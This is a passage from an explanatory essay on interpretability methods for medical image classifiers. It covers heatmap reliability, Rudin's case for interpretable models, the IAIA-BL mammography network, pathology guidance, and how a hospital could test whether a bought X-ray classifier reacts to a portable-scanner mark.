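Enrichment did not help detect the classifier's errors at two of the three sites, and it was worse than confidence at all three. Combining it with confidence did not help, and Chapagai and colleagues rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for a detector calibrated at the NIH. In Hanoi, the combination made the DenseNet's detector worse. Predictions with concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often at the NIH, so the detector had learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi these predictions were more often right.

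In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with higher enrichment reduced it to 50.3%.

Enrichment is a crude measure, because a map centred on the heart counts as plausible even for a finding in the lung. A radiologist who compares the map with the specific finding might do better, but Chapagai and colleagues didn't test readers. Still, their explanation is convincing. A confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence, which lies in the chest just as real evidence does.

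These results support Rudin's warning about harm in settings where a sensible-looking heatmap reassures staff. They don't show that an interpretable model would have given better warnings, since the study didn't include one.

### Is an equally accurate model available?

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as age and number of arrests, where simple and complex models often perform similarly. For images, she acknowledges that deep learning brings major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define.

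Her general reason for expecting a good interpretable model uses the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error $L$ is close to that of the best model $f^*$:

$$R_\epsilon=\{f:\;L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\}$$

If the data allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, at least one of them is probably interpretable. This makes it plausible that an accurate interpretable model exists, but doesn't prove it. For example, retraining ResNet-50 from different random starting weights produces another model of similar accuracy, but the new network is no easier to interpret than the old one. Rudin also accepts that the interpretable models may be hard to find.

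Mammography provides one of the better examples for her side. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) presents IAIA-BL, a prototype network that classifies the margin of a breast mass, one of the features radiologists use to judge whether the mass is cancerous. IAIA-BL matched or beat both ProtoPNet and an ordinary VGG-16 at this task, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

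The network's labels also agreed well with those of the physician who annotated the images. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

IAIA-BL's agreement with the physician's labels reached a kappa of 0.74. If the three categories were equally common, that would mean agreement on about 83% of the images. Earlier studies found kappas of 0.48 to 0.65 between physicians. The comparison probably favors the network, because it seems to have learned from the same physician's labels. The earlier studies also used different images.

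For predicting cancer, IAIA-BL had an AUROC of 0.84 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.94), and radiologists' estimates had an AUROC of 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97). The intervals are too wide to tell how large the gap is. Some gap would be unsurprising, because the network can use only the margin, while radiologists can consider the whole image. Restricting a model to evidence that people can name makes the model easier to check but may discard useful information.

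ProtoPNet, like VGG-16, used regions entirely outside the area containing the lesion, and *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* advises against using either network in practice. Prototypes alone did not confine the classifier to the relevant tissue. IAIA-BL did better because its designers also restricted which regions it could use.

Other interpretable parts can mislead. Concept scores can leak information about the class, and ProtoPNet's bird prototypes hid a reliance on JPEG compression. Rudin mentions a network that had learned to read the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicates the type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed this. She is probably right about a printed word, and she concedes that a post-hoc method can be enough when the fault has a specific location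 in the image, which compression does not.

The remaining objection is that converting a network takes time and computation, and can lower its accuracy by anything from almost nothing to several percentage points. Rudin replies that in high-stakes work, analysts' time and computing time cost less than a flawed model. This is a good reason for a developer to try an interpretable model before building a black box, but it is less helpful to a hospital that has no training data and no right to alter the model it bought.

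### Recommendations from pathology

Innani and colleagues don't treat replacing the network as the default for software that reads tissue slides. They consider explanations a strong contributor to trust, especially for high-stakes decisions and in a product's early years, but not always a strict requirement. They cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, which classed performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability only as recommended.

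Their August 2026 recommendations match methods to five questions. They suggest Grad-CAM or attention maps for seeing where a model focused, or LIME and RISE if the model is a vendor's closed one. They suggest LRP or Integrated Gradients for measuring how much each feature contributed, and occlusion or RISE for finding out whether a region influenced the output. For reasons in clinical terms, they suggest concepts and prototypes.

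The answer to the fifth question, what would flip the prediction, depends on why the case is doubtful. If a slide lies close to the boundary between two labels, the user should search for the smallest change that crosses it. If the nearest training cases have conflicting labels, showing those cases reveals that the model has learned this kind of case poorly. If no training case is similar, a trust score, which measures the distance to labelled neighbours, can flag the slide for review.

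Innani and colleagues also recommend that tests cover tissue with a blur or with neighbouring tissue instead of a black square. They advise users to report at least one gradient-based and one covering method together and to describe any disagreement. They say a visual check may suffice for low-risk uses such as sorting slides, but high-risk uses should require several methods and tests at several hospitals.

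This is expert judgement, because the evidence for a tested procedure doesn't exist yet. Innani and colleagues surveyed more than 100 studies and found that only a few checked a region's influence, the meaning of the concepts and robustness across hospitals together. Two methods that agree can also miss the same problem. For example, neither Grad-CAM nor occlusion would reveal that a classifier responds to the overall tint that one laboratory's stain gives its slides.

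### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on whether the weights may change. They must stay fixed if a vendor controls them, or if someone has to account for a decision the network has already made. The choice then depends on which images are available, because concept and prototype methods need a collection of them and retraining also needs labels. Finally, it depends on whether the user wants to know where the evidence is, what it is, or why the network scored one class above another.

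| Situation | Question | Method | Cost | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Where? | Occlusion or RISE | 49 to thousands of runs per picture | Repeat with two or more realistic fill-ins |
| Weights readable but fixed | Where? | Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients | 1 to 300 gradients per picture | Blank single patches and compare the order |
| Weights readable but fixed | Why A and not B? | Grad-CAM on the difference between the logits, without the final ReLU | 1 gradient | Cover the region and record both scores |
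| Weights fixed, pictures available | What? | TCAV for a suspected concept, CRAFT or EPIC for an open search | Example pictures; up to 16 hours for EPIC | Edit the supposed feature and rerun |
| Weights may change, labelled pictures available | Where, exactly? | B-cos conversion | Up to 90 rounds of training | Compare old and new labels picture by picture |
| Weights may change, concepts known | What? | Concept bottleneck | Concept labels, or a program that supplies them | Test for leakage and correct some concepts by hand |
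| New network allowed | What? | Prototype network | Full training, plus marked regions if possible | Change compression and background, and see whether the matches survive |

Someone who has access only to the network's scores can still investigate what in an image it responded to, or why it favoured class A over class B, by editing the image and recording the scores for both classes. They must already suspect a specific feature, such as the colour of the fur.

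It also matters who reads the explanation. An engineer looking for faults can use a coarse map, because they can follow it up by testing the network on edited images. A radiologist with a few minutes per patient doesn't have time for that, and should see the network's confidence, checked against local cases, before any heatmap.

The harm an error does determines how much checking is enough and whether a less accurate replacement is acceptable. Suppose an interpretable network makes 100 more mistakes than the old one per 10,000 pictures. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the change is worthwhile only if the new network's explanations help people correct over 100 more mistakes than they would with the old one, after subtracting any correct labels they wrongly overrule. User studies so far don't justify assuming this. If a missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm, the two kinds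 of mistake need separate counts.

### A hospital that suspects scanner marks

Suppose a hospital has bought an X-ray classifier that returns a probability of pneumonia. The hospital can't see or change the weights and doesn't have the training data. Staff notice many positive results on X-rays from the portable machine, which prints a mark in one corner, and suspect the classifier uses the mark.

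The raw numbers aren't enough to settle this. Patients who need a portable X-ray are often too ill to leave their beds, so more of them may really have pneumonia. The threshold could also be wrong for this hospital. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their DenseNet from the NIH to Stanford, the share of edema cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, even though it still ranked those cases well. The staff should start with local X-rays that have confirmed diagnoses and compare the two machines separately for patients with and without pneumonia.

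A heatmap isn't the best next step, because the hospital already has a specific suspicion. It can test the mark directly. For each of $n$ X-rays, staff make one copy with the mark replaced by the surrounding background and another in which they treat an equally large, empty part of the border the same way. With $s$ for the classifier's score, the effect of the mark is

$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[s(x_i^{\text{border edited}})-s(x_i^{\text{mark removed}})\big]$$

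The second copy controls for any reaction to editing itself. If removing the mark from 100 X-rays lowers the probability by 0.20 on average and editing the border lowers it by 0.02, then $\Delta$ is 0.18. With a standard deviation of 0.25 between X-rays, the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.23, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Staff should also paste the mark onto X-rays from the other machine. If their scores rise, the classifier responds to the mark on X-rays from both machines. The whole test takes a few hundred runs.

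Occlusion can reveal marks that nobody suspected. Moving a square over 49 positions on each of 200 X-rays takes 9,800 runs, and averaging the results by position would show whether the corners or edges matter across many patients. RISE would take far more runs, which could be expensive if the vendor charges for each one.

If removing the mark has no effect, the classifier may still recognise the portable machine by the contrast, sharpness or noise of its images. The hospital can adjust the contrast and sharpness of one machine's X-rays to resemble the other's and again measure how the score changes.

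If the mark does affect the classifier's output, the hospital can remove it from every X-ray before classification. This keeps the weights the same but changes the input, so staff have to measure accuracy again on the confirmed cases and set a new threshold. They should also rerun past X-rays with the mark removed and ask a radiologist to reread those whose label changes. If the classifier responds to contrast or noise instead, removing the mark won't help, and the vendor has to retrain the classifier on data in which the type of machine doesn't predict the disease.

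Until then, the hospital could stop using the classifier for portable X-rays or buy an interpretable one. A prototype or concept network trained on similar data could have learned the same shortcut, so the hospital should run the same edited X-rays through any replacement before paying for it.
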